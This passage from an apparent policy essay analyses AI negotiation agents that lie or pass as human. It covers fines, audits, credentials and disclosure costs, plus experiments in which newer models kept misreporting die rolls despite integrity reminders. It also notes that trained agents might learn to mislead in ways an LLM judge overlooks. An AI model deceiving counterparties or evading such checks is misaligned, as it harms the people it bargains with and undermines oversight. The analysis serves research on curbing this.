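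European fines are much larger, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppose a vendor's hidden agents, with an accuracy of 0.7, bargain for its customers with suppliers like Ana over a total surplus of €1 billion. The customers gain about €11 million. If the vendor collects a tenth of that in extra fees, a €15 million fine deters it if the chance of being fined is above about 7.5%. If the customers promise to cover the fine, the chance has to be about 75%, because the expected fine must then outweigh their whole gain. These are maximum fines, and an authority would probably impose less for a first offence.

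Ordinary damages can also make some lies unprofitable. In the earlier desk example, the seller gained a total of $20 by lying to ten buyers, six of whom paid $10 too much. If she invented a rival bid, each of the six could claim $10 back, and two successful claims would wipe out her gain. But hardly anyone sues over $10, and if she lied only about her lowest price, the buyers probably have no claim.

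### Rules, bans and training

Firms that want honest agents can start by changing how they instruct them. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how the machine would carry out their wishes. Their results support this, since honesty was five times as common with explicit rules as with the dial, though a quarter of the people who wrote rules still cheated. A procurement system could let the agent cite only the costs and rival quotes in a file that an employee has approved. To make the agent cite a false quote, someone would then have to enter it by hand, which would leave evidence.

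Telling a language model not to lie does not reliably stop it from lying. Köbis and colleagues tried three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system instructions, which developers normally use to set a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the principal's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six versions. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban appeared at the end of the request.

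For a bargaining agent, such a ban would have to name particular lies, such as stating a false minimum or inventing a competitor's bid. It could help a firm that fears accidental lies, but a firm that wants its agent to lie can leave the ban out of the request it writes, unless the vendor adds it automatically.

Developers could also train agents to be honest by subtracting from their reward for each lie. In the desk example, each lie gained the seller $2 on average. If a judge caught every lie, a deduction of slightly more than $2 would make the truth more profitable in training. If the judge caught half, the deduction would have to be more than $4. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't include such a deduction, so their experiment can't show how well one would work.

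The judge is the weak point of this approach. Language models agreed poorly when Zhu and colleagues had them count lies in the same transcripts, and a judge that mistakes a greedy offer for a lie would train the agent to ask for less. An agent might also learn to mislead in ways that the judge overlooks, such as selective praise. Penalizing only claims that contradict a known number would keep greedy offers from being counted as lies, but it wouldn't catch selective praise. Huan's simulated sales conversations at least suggest that an honest agent can still make some of the sales that lying would win.

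### Claims that somebody can check

The honest desk seller, whose floor was $80, lost a sale because a buyer who would have paid $90 couldn't believe her. If she could prove her floor, he would raise his offer to $80 and the deal would go ahead, but almost all of the gain would go to him because he makes the only offer. If they instead split the difference between $80 and $90, the price would be $85 and each would gain $5. Proof is therefore worth most to an honest seller when she has some power over the price.

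An auditor could check an agent's claims by comparing its messages with the limits on file. If the auditor samples 1% of negotiations and a lie gains $2 on average, a penalty above $200 per lie found would make lying unprofitable. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would make such audits cheaper. A firm could still cheat by entering $80 as the agent's limit and letting a manager approve exceptions down to $60. The agent's statement would match the file but mislead the supplier just as badly, so the auditor would have to check the exceptions too.

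A neutral program could also act as the confidential mediator described earlier, but only if both firms trusted it with their real limits.

Checking that an agent is a machine is easier than checking its prices. The Commission's guidelines suggest that agents could carry digital credentials in an electronic wallet to verify their identity and what their principal has authorised them to do. These would stop an agent from pretending to act for a firm that never hired it. They wouldn't expose an agent that shows no credential and lets people assume it is human, unless human negotiators had to carry credentials too.

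### What disclosure costs honest agents

A duty to disclose that an agent is an AI applies even to agents that bargain fairly, and people offer less because of the label itself. In Godazgar's experiment, players labelled AI earned 18% less, although all of them were human. A small firm that can't afford human negotiators may therefore lose deals to a larger one that can. Ishowo-Oloko's results suggest that both sides can lose, since people who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more.

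But part of the agent's loss is the other person's gain. When the agent with α = 0.7 discloses, it loses 11 cents per ten-dollar game in which it proposes. If Ana gets exactly her threshold each time, her average earnings from the same proposals rise by 41 cents, from $2.80 to $3.21, because she gets more from each deal and the agent's better accuracy leads to more deals. Without the accuracy gain, disclosure would shift 28 cents from the agent to her and leave their combined earnings unchanged. Even then, it would be odd to count the agent's loss as the cost of the law and ignore her gain.

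This reply doesn't cover people who hang up because a machine is selling to them. If a customer refuses a useful product for that reason, her only gain to offset the seller's loss is avoiding a conversation she didn't want. The objection is therefore stronger for sales calls than for procurement.

A disclosure rule that binds every firm also costs an honest firm less than disclosing alone would, because its rivals must disclose their agents too instead of passing them off as people. Firms with human negotiators still have an advantage over those that disclose agents. An honest agent can also gain from its label once customers have learned from experience, as Jiang's generous bots did, and the European duty to name the principal should help it build a reputation of its own.
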